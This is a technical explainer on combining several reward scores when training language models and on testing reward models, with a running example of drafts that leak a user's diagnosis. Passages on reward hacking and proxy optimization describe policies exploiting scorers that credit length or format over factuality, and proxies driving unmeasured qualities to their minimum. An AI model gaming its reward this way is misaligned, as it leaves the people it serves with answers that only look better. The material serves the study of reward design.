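An outcome lies on the Pareto front if no alternative is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. *Beyond Compromise* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for policies trained on several rewards. All four drafts are on the front. A has the best factuality and sensitivity scores, and C has the best personalization score. B scores higher than C on factuality and higher than A and D on personalization, while D beats each of the others on at least one score. Being on the front is therefore a weak recommendation, since the draft with the diagnosis is on it too.

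If all the weights are positive, the winner of a weighted sum is always on the front. The usual objection is that the reverse fails: some answers on the front never win, whatever the weights. To see this, suppose the assistant has written only A, C and a compromise called E, with scores (0.60, 0.65, 0.05). E is on the front, because it is more personal than A and more factual than C. To beat A it needs

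0.30a − 0.30b − 0.05c > 0

so a must be greater than b. To beat C it needs 0.25b > 0.35a, so b must be at least 1.4 times a. No weights satisfy both conditions.

But training maximizes average scores, and a policy can randomize. One that writes A half the time and C half the time averages 0.625 for personalization, 0.675 for factuality and 0.025 for sensitivity, which beats E on all three. In general, mixing two policies mixes their average scores in the same proportions. The set of reachable averages therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. By a standard theorem of geometry, every point on the front of a convex set has the highest weighted total for some set of non-negative weights. Points on a straight stretch of the front tie, and a KL penalty breaks the ties.

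The objection therefore fails for averages over all possible policies, but it holds for single answers. The mixed policy gives half the users a dull message and the other half an invented fact. A developer who wants every user to get a decent compromise could reasonably prefer E, which no weighted sum will produce.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) tests weighted sums on a toy problem in which the input and output are numbers between 0 and 1 and the true Pareto front is known. The outputs of a small network trained on comparisons generated from a weighted sum of two rewards missed large parts of the front. Maximizing one reward while requiring a minimum for the other came close to the front.

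The experiment used two pairs of reward formulas, which suggest different causes. In the first pair, both rewards are concave in the output, so varying the weight would produce the whole Pareto front, while a single weight gives only one point on it. In the second pair, both rewards are convex, so the best output under any weighted sum is 0 or 1, and no weight can select a compromise between them, like E.

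The convexity argument covers all possible policies, but training adjusts a network's parameters, and the problem is not concave in those parameters. Tan and colleagues argue that conflicting rewards can cancel each other's updates before the policy reaches a better compromise. Their method shrinks a score's negative advantage whenever the other scores' combined advantage is positive. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an LLM judge gave it an average rating of 7.49, compared with 7.13 for the best alternative, which was trained on a single reward. The method looks risky for a privacy score, because when a draft like B gains on personalization and factuality, it would shrink the penalty for revealing the diagnosis.

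### Limits on single answers and limits on averages

A limit sets a value that a score must meet, and a better score elsewhere can't make up for missing it. Suppose the developer requires F of at least 0.8 and S of at most 0.1, then takes the remaining draft with the highest P. C fails on factuality, with 0.40. B fails on sensitivity, with 0.80, and no amount of personalization can make up for the diagnosis. A and D pass, and the developer takes D because its P is 0.60, compared with 0.30 for A.

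That works for choosing among finished drafts. In training, developers usually put the limits on average scores, as Safe RLHF does with its learned cost. The standard tool is the Lagrange multiplier, an adjustable weight attached to each limit. With multipliers λF and λS, the objective becomes

average P + λF × (average F − 0.8) + λS × (0.1 − average S) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

The policy maximizes this expression while the multipliers move to minimize it. Such primal-dual methods alternate between the two:

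1. Start with both multipliers at zero.
2. Update the policy using the reward P + λF × F − λS × S.
3. Sample answers and measure average F and average S.
4. Raise a multiplier in proportion to how far the policy breaks its limit. If there is room to spare, lower the multiplier, but never below zero.
5. Return to step 2.

A simplified version of this process on the four drafts leaves out the KL penalty, has the policy pick the highest-scoring draft each time, and changes each multiplier by the full size of the gap. The policy starts with C, which has the highest P. C's factuality is 0.40 too low, so λF rises to 0.40. Now B leads, with 0.90 + 0.36 = 1.26. B's sensitivity is 0.70 too high, so λS rises to 0.70, while λF falls to 0.30 because B's factuality is 0.10 above the minimum. With those multipliers C leads again, at 1.035. So far the policy has alternated between C, which breaks the factuality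 limit, and B, which breaks the sensitivity limit.

The exact solution is a mixture of drafts B, C and D, which all total 1.21 at λF = 0.7 and λS = 0.4, while A totals 0.965. The best mixture that meets both limits sends D in 11 messages out of 15, C in 3 and B in 1. It averages 0.80 for factuality, 0.10 for sensitivity and 0.69 for personalization, where always sending D would average 0.60 for personalization. Under these average limits, a fifth of the best policy's messages therefore contain an invented fact, and one in fifteen reveals the diagnosis.

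This is a serious weakness for privacy, because a single message can reveal someone's diagnosis even when the average is good. A developer who needs every message to pass can check each one before sending it. Another option is to score each message 1 if it breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't, so that the average is the share of messages that break the rule, and then set a very low limit on that average.

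### What the work on limits proves and shows

Li, Ju and Shroff study this oscillation. Over the set of all policies, the objective is concave in the policy and linear in the multipliers, which is favourable for optimization. But the standard method guarantees convergence only for the average of the policies it produces, while a developer deploys the last one.

An example with two possible answers demonstrates the problem. One answer earns the reward but may appear at most 30% of the time. The starting model already produces it 30% of the time, so the best policy is to leave the model unchanged, but the standard method keeps oscillating.

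Their remedy is an optimistic method, which takes a trial step for both the policy and the multipliers, then uses the trial values to make the real step. They prove that the last policy approaches the optimum at a geometric rate if some policy meets every limit with room to spare, the rewards are bounded, and the starting model gives every answer some probability. For a neural network, they prove only that training ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on the errors in each update.

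Li, Ju and Shroff also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Safe RLHF's reward and cost models. They chose step sizes large enough to make the standard method unstable, and the optimistic version ended with better scores for both helpfulness and safety. This is decent evidence about stability at large step sizes, but much weaker evidence of safer answers, because learned reward and safety models graded them.

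Agnihotri and colleagues' method, MOPO, sets limits on preferences instead of scores. It maximizes the probability that an answer beats a comparison answer on a primary quality, while keeping the same probability for every other quality above a minimum. The solution again multiplies the starting model by an exponential, whose exponent contains the primary preference plus each other preference times its multiplier. MOPO therefore still uses a weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weights.

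Estimates from a limited dataset can be too favourable, so MOPO applies each floor to a deliberately pessimistic estimate. The right floor is unknown in advance, so the algorithm periodically resets it to a fraction of what a recent version of the policy achieved. This helps the policy improve steadily, but because the floor changes with recent performance, it can't represent a fixed rule, such as at most one disclosure in a thousand messages.

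In the experiments, MOPO did better than rival methods, though not on every measure. With the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr on a summarization task, it scored 0.60 for avoiding hallucination and 0.55 for faithfulness to the source, compared with 0.56 and 0.53 for PARM, the strongest rival. When the two rewards were human preference and faithfulness, PARM scored higher, with 0.52 and 0.46 against MOPO's 0.50 and 0.44. When the rewards were helpfulness, humour and harmlessness, MOPO had the highest helpfulness and humour scores of the multi-reward methods (0.39 and 0.22), but PARM scored higher on harmlessness (0.23 against 0.17). All these figures come from reward models. Agnihotri and colleagues leave a rigorous theory of MOPO to future work.

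They do prove that a different shortcut, training one model per score and then averaging the models' parameters, can miss the best policy. In their example, a tiny network with three possible answers, no average of the three specialist models matches the best policy for score weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (Ghari, Sciabola and Wang, 2025) proposes a compromise that averages the specialists every m steps and continues training from the result. Averaging after every step is equivalent to training on the weighted sum, while averaging once at the end is the original shortcut. The paper's theorem bounds the remaining error, but it assumes convex losses, which large language models don't have.

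### Products and "all must pass"

Multiplying scores is another way to stop one from making up for another. The product P × F × (1 − S) gives:

- A: 0.30 × 0.95 × 1.00 = 0.285
- B: 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.20 = 0.162
- C: 0.95 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.361
- D: 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.513

D wins clearly, and B, which won under weights (3, 3, 1), comes last. OpenAI's safe-completion reward also multiplies scores, while Llama 2's reward switches between two scores.

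Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a version of this rule for scorers trained on comparisons. They call an answer good on some quality if people would prefer it to a chosen reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the probability of that is σ(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference answer's score. If the judgements on different qualities are independent once the request and answer are fixed, the probability that the answer is good on all of them is the product of these probabilities. Its logarithm is the new reward:

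u = log σ(r₁ − r₁,ref) + … + log σ(r_n − r_n,ref)

Training on u with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies each answer's starting probability by p^(1/β), where p is the probability that the answer is good on everything.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues compare an answer that has a 0.9 chance of being good on each of two qualities with one that has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. The raw Bradley–Terry scores add up to about 4.4 for both answers (2.20 + 2.20 for the balanced one and −0.20 + 4.60 for the lopsided one). Multiplying the chances instead gives 0.81 and 0.45, so with β = 1 the balanced answer gains a factor of about 1.8 over the lopsided one.

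The transformation gives diminishing returns. Another point of r adds nearly a whole point to u when the score is far below its reference, but almost nothing when it is far above. Raising the chance that an answer is good from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the answer's relative probability by ten under the raw score, but only by 1.01 under the transformed one. This also limits reward hacking, since there is little reward for raising a score into a range where the scorer can't distinguish between answers.

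The rule is still a soft version of "all must pass". If P, F and 1 − S were the probabilities in question, the four drafts started out equally likely, and β were 1, draft B would make up 12% of the output.

The reference answers replace the weights in determining how much each score influences training. If a score has a low reference, most answers soon exceed it and training concentrates on the other scores. For harmlessness alone, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness alone, they used the 85th percentile of the starting model's answers to the same request. The formula also assumes that the scores were learned from comparisons. A factuality reward of 0.75 for three supported claims out of four is not a probability that the answer is good, so it would need to be converted first.

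They trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless, and counted an answer as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both. The transformed sum did better than the best of nine weighted sums, in both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. The gain appeared even while the policy was close to its starting point and had little chance to hack the reward, so part of it seems to come from requiring both qualities at once. A larger reward model judged the answers. It was not used in training, but it had learned from the same human comparisons and may share their blind spots.

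### Qualities that no score measures

All of these rules combine only the scores a developer has. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what can happen to qualities that no score measures. In its model, the world has several attributes, and a proxy reward increases with some of them and ignores the others. The paper proves that if optimizing the proxy converges, every ignored attribute ends at its minimum.

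Suppose the process had settled with an omitted attribute still above its minimum. The optimizer could then lower that attribute and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy rewards. The proxy would rise, which contradicts the assumption that the process had settled.

The office party example shows this on a small scale. If the developer leaves out sensitivity and adds P and F, the totals are 1.25, 1.80, 1.35 and 1.50, so B scores highest. But optimization may never settle, and even if it does, the outcome is not always bad. The theorem also assumes that the attributes compete for resources, whereas a message can often be made more polite without becoming less accurate. In addition, a KL penalty stops the policy well short of the extreme. The theorem is best read as a warning about strong optimization when attributes compete.

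A proxy can also fail by giving slightly too much credit for an intermediate goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at an intermediate goal or move on to the final one, which gives a large reward but then keeps the agent in an ordinary state for a very long time. If the proxy even slightly rewards being at the intermediate goal, the policy with the highest average proxy reward stays there and never reaches the final goal. The example depends on behaviour over many steps, so it matters more for long tasks than for single messages.

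### Adding first or normalizing first

With several rewards, GRPO adds them up and then normalizes the total within each group of answers. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows how this discards information.

Suppose two answers are each scored on two rewards, and each reward is worth 0 or 1. If the totals are (0, 1), the mean is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.707 and the advantages are −0.707 and +0.707. If the totals are (0, 2), the mean is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.414, but the advantages are the same, so an answer that earns both rewards is reinforced no more than one that earns a single reward.

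Their method, GDPO, normalizes each reward within the group first and then adds:

A = w₁ × (r₁ − mean of r₁) / (SD of r₁) + … + w_n × (r_n − mean of r_n) / (SD of r_n)

When two answers have total rewards of 0 and 2, each reward contributes ±0.707, so the advantages are −1.414 and +1.414. When the totals are 0 and 1, only one reward differs between the answers, so the advantages are ±0.707. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

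GDPO gives no signal when two equally weighted rewards trade off one for one, because the normalized rewards are exact opposites and cancel. For example, three answers that score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other have equal totals, and GDPO can't separate them. Liu and colleagues suggest that it still gives a signal in this case, but that is true only if the weights differ.

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the argument to rewards that can take any value. They prove that, with the competing answers held fixed, GRPO's advantage depends on an answer's rewards only through their total. That is arguably what a weighted sum is for, since equal totals are supposed to mean equal value. GDPO does more than sharpen the signal. It divides each score by its own spread within the group, which changes the effective weights from one request to the next. With weights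 (1, 1, 1), the advantages of the four drafts before any rescaling across the batch are:

| Method | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: add, then normalize | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.27 | 1.07 |
| GDPO: normalize, then add | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.17 | 0.60 |

GDPO makes C, which contains an invented fact, less likely, whereas GRPO makes it more likely. But GDPO also penalizes the diagnosis in B less. The push against B is 1.25 times as strong as the push towards D under GRPO, but only 0.6 times as strong under GDPO. This is because sensitivity has the widest spread in this group, so GDPO divides it by the largest number.

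Liu and colleagues first compared the methods on tool calling, with one reward for the right call and one for the right format. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters five times with each method. On average, GRPO reached 30.2% accuracy with 76.3% of outputs correctly formatted, and GDPO reached 32.8% accuracy with 80.7% correctly formatted. They also tried GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation, which gives (0, 1) and (0, 2) different advantages. Accuracy was 29.3%, but 0% of outputs were correctly formatted.

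One coding experiment rewarded answers for passing tests, staying short and running without errors. Models trained with GDPO and GRPO both passed 65.6% of tests on the CodeContests benchmark, but GDPO led to fewer programs with errors (2.5% against 3.9%) and fewer overlong answers (15.8% against 19.3%). GRPO was slightly ahead on a few other measures.

All of these rewards are mechanical checks, so they are more reliable than a learned score for taste or privacy. Ye and colleagues used rewards closer to learned scores. They trained models to describe images, using rewards from language and vision models for correctness, coverage and writing quality. They report that separate normalization improved on GRPO, and their 3-billion-parameter model gained on all three of their main benchmarks. A rival model trained only for usefulness gained more on its own benchmark (12.6 points against 5.0) but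 lost 16.6 points on a benchmark of overall preference, and its captions were three times as long as the original model's.

### Making an easy reward depend on a hard one

Changing the weights may not have the expected effect when one reward is much easier to earn than another. Liu and colleagues trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. The models reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, and correctness fell at first. Cutting the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

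They had more success with a conditional reward, which pays for a short answer only if the answer is also correct. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the results for a 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
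| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

The conditional reward raised accuracy with both methods but led to more long answers. It also made the effect of changing the weights more predictable, since lowering the length weight now steadily increased the share of long answers.

The same device suits the party message, because matching a user's style is probably easier than getting the facts right. If personalization counts only when F is at least 0.8 and S is at most 0.1, B and C get no credit for it. With weights (3, 3, 1), the totals become 3.75 for A, 1.90 for B, 1.15 for C and 4.45 for D. D also wins under the other two sets of weights. The drawback is that the threshold is sharp. A draft with F of 0.79 loses all its credit for personalization, so a small error by the factuality scorer can change which draft wins.

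### Normalization hides how serious a violation is

Separate normalization creates a particular problem for penalties. Suppose the assistant writes eight answers to a request and the sensitivity scorer subtracts k points from one of them and nothing from the others. The mean is −k/8, so the penalized answer is 7k/8 below it. The standard deviation is about 0.354k, and the normalized advantage is

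−0.875k / 0.354k ≈ −2.47

The factor k cancels, so a 0.1-point penalty for a mildly rude word and a 100-point penalty for a leaked diagnosis produce the same training signal. Rescaling the whole batch doesn't restore the difference, because it divides both signals by the same number.

The size of the penalty depends instead on how many answers break the rule. If four of the eight leak the diagnosis, each gets only −0.94. If all eight do, the penalty contributes nothing, so training on that request does not discourage the leak. Meaningless variation is also amplified. If one answer's sensitivity score is 0.001 below seven otherwise identical scores, that answer also gets −2.47.

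The developer therefore has to restore severity after normalizing, using weights that depend on the kind of violation. For example, the developer could score insults and disclosures separately and give disclosures a much higher weight. A single larger weight on sensitivity would increase the penalty for the rude word just as much as the penalty for a disclosure. For the worst violations, a limit that no other score can offset is safer.

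## Testing each scorer on labelled examples

Weights and limits act on whatever a score measures, which may not be what its name suggests. Amatya and colleagues checked this for factuality by using the reward from each of the five methods they had retrained to grade the answers from all five, adjusting for length. The rewards gave results that conflicted with one another and with factuality benchmarks. FLAME's reward ranked the original model's answers above those of the model FLAME had trained. FactGRPO's reward favored answers from the model FactGRPO had trained only because all the others failed its format check. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the rewards give higher scores for length, format or brevity instead of for the factuality that the benchmarks measure.

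A developer can look for such problems before using the scorers to train a language model, by testing them on answers whose qualities are already known. In a ranking test, the scorer must rank a good answer above answers that are worse in one respect, such as factual accuracy. In a damage test, an editor makes an answer worse in one respect and the developer records how far each score falls. The ranking test shows whether a score responds to the quality it is named for. The damage test is needed to show whether it also responds to other qualities, so the developer has to check every score, including those that should not change.

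### Ranking answers by factuality and safety

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a ranking test with 1,865 requests in six parts, including factuality and safety. Each factuality or safety item has one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

The factuality part has 475 requests from real chat users. Language models answered some of them normally and some under an instruction to include subtle errors. Two LLM judges classified each answer as accurate or inaccurate, and the team kept a label only when both agreed. The safety part has 450 requests, each with one answer that declines the request and three that comply. The team checked all of these items by hand.

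These are some of the best scorers on their list, with the percentage of items on which each ranked the right answer first:

| Scorer | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit (Qwen 2.5, 72B) | 87.2 | 91.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | 84.6 | 96.7 |
| Claude Opus 4, prompted as a judge | 82.7 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2 (Gemma 2, 27B) | 76.7 | 96.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge | 75.5 | 88.1 |

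All five models date from 2025 or earlier. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2* page, which covers 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated.

The abilities to judge safety and factuality are partly independent. The Gemma scorer scores highest in the table on safety but is more than ten points behind LMUnit on factuality. Training data explains some of this difference. When Malik and colleagues trained their own reward models, one public preference dataset helped more with safety and another with factuality.

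Separate results can also show a loss that an average would partly hide. In *VERA*, Xu, Razak and colleagues (2026) retrained LLM judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. The judges improved on five of the six parts of RewardBench 2, but their safety scores fell from 81.4% to 50.4% for the 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81.1% to 57.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one.

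However, these separate tests usually apply to a single overall score. A factuality result of 84.6% means that the overall score is usually lower when the facts are wrong. It doesn't mean that the scorer rates factuality separately, or that a low score indicates a factual error. A scorer that favoured every refusal would also get full marks on the safety part. RM-Bench, an older benchmark, guards against this by including requests that an assistant should answer as well as ones it should refuse. Neither kind of request covers the party message, where the request is harmless and the mistake is to mention the diagnosis. RewardBench 2 also has no part for individual taste, which Personalized RewardBench tests.

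### Wrong labels and what the rankings predict

Some labels in such benchmarks are wrong. To find them, Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, ran 114 models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Stronger models should match a correct label more often than weaker ones. Land and Bikel fitted two curves to each item's results, one on which the strongest models always match the label and one on which they never do, and flagged the item if the second curve fitted better. A language model that weighed several strong models' assessments judged 95% of the 200 most suspicious items to be mislabelled. In one item, the answer labelled as better stated that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

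Most reward models agreed with about 38% of the wrong labels the method found. Skywork-Reward-V2, second on factuality in the table above, agreed with 78%. It was trained on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, so its training data may include some test items, or its developers may have tuned it to the benchmarks. The method flagged less than 5% of items, so agreement with wrong labels could add only about two points to an average score. But if the training data includes test items, the model's results on correctly labelled ones are too high as well.

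The rankings do predict some practical results. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven other benchmarks. Average RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with the results, and scores on the factuality part correlated most strongly. The scores were much less useful for choosing a reward model for PPO training. Across 17 reward models, those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies, and some of the highest scorers produced poor ones because they came from a different base model than the policy.

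### Damaging one quality at a time

Multi-Head ProbeRM, which Wang, Wu and colleagues published in November 2026, gives each answer five separate scores. They first trained Qwen3, an open-weight language model, to predict overall preferences, and then froze it. Five heads, each a linear function of the model's internal activations, produce scores from 1 to 5. For the training data, two language models rated 18,800 answers against 25 written criteria. The final reward is the plain average of the five scores.

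The heads score accuracy, compliance (following instructions), clarity, coverage, and fidelity (keeping to the tone and context the user has set). None scores safety or privacy, or adapts to an individual user.

For the damage test, a language model rewrote 200 good answers five times each, spoiling a different quality each time. Human reviewers corrected the edits so that each mainly affected the intended quality. The smaller version of ProbeRM, with 4 billion parameters, then scored the originals and the damaged versions. The average falls were:

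| Quality damaged | Accuracy | Compliance | Clarity | Coverage | Fidelity | Answers whose target score fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | **0.153** | 0.107 | 0.058 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 88.0% |
| Compliance | 0.332 | **0.633** | 0.274 | 0.386 | 0.389 | 95.5% |
| Clarity | 0.630 | 0.858 | **0.929** | 0.673 | 0.578 | 100.0% |
| Coverage | 0.059 | 0.085 | 0.066 | **0.140** | 0.076 | 87.5% |
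| Fidelity | 0.125 | 0.159 | 0.076 | 0.105 | **0.174** | 100.0% |

In every row the target score falls furthest, and it falls for at least seven answers in eight. Wang, Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the model disentangles the five criteria. That seems too strong, because the other scores fall too. Damaging either clarity or fidelity lowers the compliance score 92% as much as it lowers the target score.

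The accuracy column is more worrying if the accuracy head is to be used as a factuality reward. Adding false facts lowers the accuracy score by 0.15, but making the writing unclear lowers it by 0.63. After the edits, answers with false facts average 3.65 for accuracy, higher than the 3.18 average for unclear answers, whose facts the editor was not meant to change.

The edits may not have been equally severe, since an editor might garble a whole page in one answer but change only one date in another. The table therefore can't establish that the accuracy head is more sensitive to style than to facts. But it does show that unclear writing can produce a low accuracy score, which makes the score hard to interpret on its own.

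The heads carry some separate information. For 1,200 other answers, Wang, Wu and colleagues removed from each head's score the part that the other four scores could predict, and did the same with the ratings from the two language models. What remained of each score had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.79 with what remained of the rating for the same quality. This is decent evidence that each head has learned something specific to its own label, though the labels are themselves ratings by language models. Separate heads add little when the scores are used to rank answers. A single head trained on the average of the five ratings came within 0.2 points of the five-head version for the smaller model and 1.1 points for the larger one, averaged over four benchmarks.

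### Labelled scores and length

The same overlap appeared in ArmoRM, an earlier scorer from *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024). ArmoRM learned to reproduce 19 kinds of rating, including truthfulness, honesty, safety and verbosity, from eight datasets. Each dataset had only some of the ratings, so training ignored the missing ones.

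ArmoRM computes new weights for each request, so the same truthfulness score can count heavily in one conversation and hardly at all in another. A small gating network takes the request, without the answer, and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to one. It learns them from preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. This is meant to make safety count for a lot when a request invites a dangerous answer and for very little when a student wants help with algebra.

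Most of the 19 scores had a strong correlation with verbosity, so any mixture with non-negative weights would favour long answers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

adjusted score = score − λ × verbosity

The adjusted score is the original score minus λ times verbosity. They chose λ separately for each score so that the adjusted score had no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. The arithmetic is simplest with ordinary correlation, where λ is the correlation between the score and verbosity, multiplied by the score's standard deviation and divided by verbosity's. If truthfulness has a standard deviation of 0.20, verbosity has one of 0.25, and their correlation is 0.60, then λ is 0.48. A long answer with 0.70 for truthfulness and 0.90 for verbosity drops to 0.27, while a short one with 0.62 and 0.50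 drops to 0.38 and now ranks higher.

On the first version of RewardBench, ArmoRM scored 89.0, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary reward model it was built on. But the correction for length also penalizes answers that are longer for good reason, such as a full answer to a medical question, which is often longer than an evasive one. It also guarantees zero correlation between score and length only on average over the reference data, so length could still affect scores for particular kinds of request.

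### Uncorrelated scores without names

Another approach is to construct uncorrelated scores first and then find out what each one measures. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* and call the result decomposed reward models. They passed 550,000 preference pairs through a frozen model and, for each pair, subtracted the internal vector of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. Each direction works as a scorer. The method needs only choices between answers, not ratings of separate qualities.

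Luo and colleagues tested the top 100 directions on labelled pairs. With a 2-billion-parameter model, direction 9 scored the more humorous answer higher in 96.4% of pairs, compared with 69.0% for an ordinary single-score head. Direction 12 was best for storytelling and creative language. These figures are somewhat inflated because the team reports the best of 100 directions for each quality, and some qualities had little more than 80 test pairs. But the best of 100 random scorers would get only about 64% of 80 pairs right, so the humour result is far above what chance would produce.

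The qualities of most interest here separated less well. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the first direction was the best single scorer for safety, reasoning and scientific rigour, and also the best overall. In the smaller model, no direction beat the ordinary head on safety. The method therefore offers little help to a developer who wants to adjust factuality and safety independently, because the strongest uncorrelated direction appears to measure general quality, which includes both.

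### Training an overall score with attribute scores

Overlap between scores can help train a scorer. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to produce both an overall score, learned from preference pairs, and attribute scores such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, learned from ratings. Both kinds of score use the same internal representation, and training minimizes the sum of the two losses.

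Training on preference pairs and attribute ratings together improved both the overall score and the attribute scores. Preference pairs are plentiful and ratings are scarce, so the overall task improved the representation that the attribute scores depend on, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 70-billion one trained on the same ratings. The attribute ratings made the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar requests, even when the team used only the overall score. Training the two scorers separately and averaging their scores worked less well. In best-of-n sampling, that average did worse than an ordinary overall scorer because the attribute scorer was weak. The team used a larger learned reward model to judge these comparisons, so the gains are relative to that model's scores.

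Zhang, Liu and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem. Under its assumptions,

average attribute score ≥ c × overall score − ε

where c and ε are constants that don't depend on the answer. One assumption is that the attribute scores, taken together, have a non-negative correlation with overall preference. They find this reasonable because annotators usually give preferred answers better ratings. But the theorem then assumes that good qualities go together and cannot be evidence for it. It also bounds only the average, so an answer with a high overall score could be weak on correctness if its other attribute scores made up for it.

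### Inside the scorer

Outputs could be correlated because separate computations happen to agree, or because a single computation produces them all. In *reward-lens*, Nadaf (2026) investigated this inside two open models, ArmoRM and an older Skywork scorer with a single output. Nadaf found a direction in each model's internal activations for each of four qualities, using about 200 pairs each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines ranged from 0.53 to 0.92 in the Skywork model and from 0.34 to 0.95 in ArmoRM, so no two qualities were close to independent in either model.

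ArmoRM seems to use more specialized components than the Skywork model. Nadaf listed the ten components that contributed most to the score for each quality. In the Skywork model, the lists for any two qualities overlapped by 82% to 100%, measured as shared components divided by all components on either list. In ArmoRM, the overlap was 43% to 67%. Training on labelled scores may therefore make components somewhat more specialized while leaving the directions partly aligned. But the pairs could cause some of the alignment, because if the safer answer in a pair is also better written, the "safety" direction will include good writing.

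Nadaf's other main result is that the components that contribute most to a reward model's score are not necessarily the ones that affect it most. The score is an exact sum of contributions from the model's components. To measure each component's effect, Nadaf swapped its activations between the preferred and the rejected answer and recorded the change in score. The ranking by contribution did not predict the ranking by effect, with an average rank correlation of −0.26 in the Skywork model and −0.03 in ArmoRM. For helpfulness in the Skywork model, a late component had the largest contribution, but an early one had by far the largest effect. Each correlation comes from a single pair of answers, so the exact values mean little, but the evidence is enough to rule out treating a contribution as a cause without checking.

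### Why correlation weakens the weights

A developer with separate scores expects that changing one weight will change one quality. Correlation breaks that expectation. Take a factuality score and a clarity score, each scaled to a standard deviation of one, with a correlation of 0.8. If both weights are 1, the total has a correlation of

(1 + 0.8) / √(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.8) ≈ 0.95

with clarity. If the developer sets the clarity weight to zero, the total is just the factuality score, which still has a correlation of 0.80 with clarity. With uncorrelated scores, the same change would have cut the figure from 0.71 to zero. To stop favouring clarity altogether, the developer would need a clarity weight of −0.8, which is ArmoRM's length penalty applied to a different quality. Raising the factuality weight has the matching side effect of favouring clear answers more strongly.

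In ProbeRM's damage test, damaging an answer's clarity lowers the average of the five scores by 0.73, but only a quarter of that fall comes from the clarity head. If a developer removed that head and left the other weights alone, three quarters of the penalty for unclear writing would remain in the accuracy, compliance, coverage and fidelity scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues point out that each head contributes exactly one fifth of its score to the reward, but this doesn't identify which quality of the answer caused a change in the reward.

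### Spillover or real overlap

Some qualities do tend to occur together. Someone who knows a subject well tends to write about it both correctly and completely, so accuracy and coverage scores should be correlated across ordinary answers. Some of ProbeRM's criteria also overlap by design. Compliance includes following instructions about structure and formatting, and an edit that ruins an answer's clarity may well break those instructions. The large fall in the compliance score could therefore be correct.

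Two scores may correlate across ordinary answers because the qualities tend to occur together, or because one scorer is partly measuring the other quality. A crossed test can separate these explanations by varying the two qualities independently. For accuracy and clarity, it needs four versions of an answer: clear and true, clear and false, unclear and true, and unclear and false. A sound factuality scorer rates both true versions above both false ones. If its score drops when only the clarity changes, it is partly measuring clarity.

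The ProbeRM experiment comes close to this design, but it lacks an independent rating of all five qualities before and after each edit. The fall in the compliance score would be justified if human raters found that the unclear versions also followed instructions much less well, but it would be a scorer error if they found no change in compliance. The accuracy score would be the most useful to check, because making a correct sentence harder to read doesn't usually make it false.

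RM-Bench varies correctness and style independently. Each of its 1,327 requests has right and wrong answers in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting. In easy comparisons the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in hard ones the wrong answer does. In the results that *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reproduces, the Skywork scorer based on Gemma 2 27B picks the right answer in 88.9% of easy comparisons but 42.1% of hard ones, which is worse than guessing. A scorer that responded only to correctness would do equally well on both, so this is strong evidence that style affects its scores.

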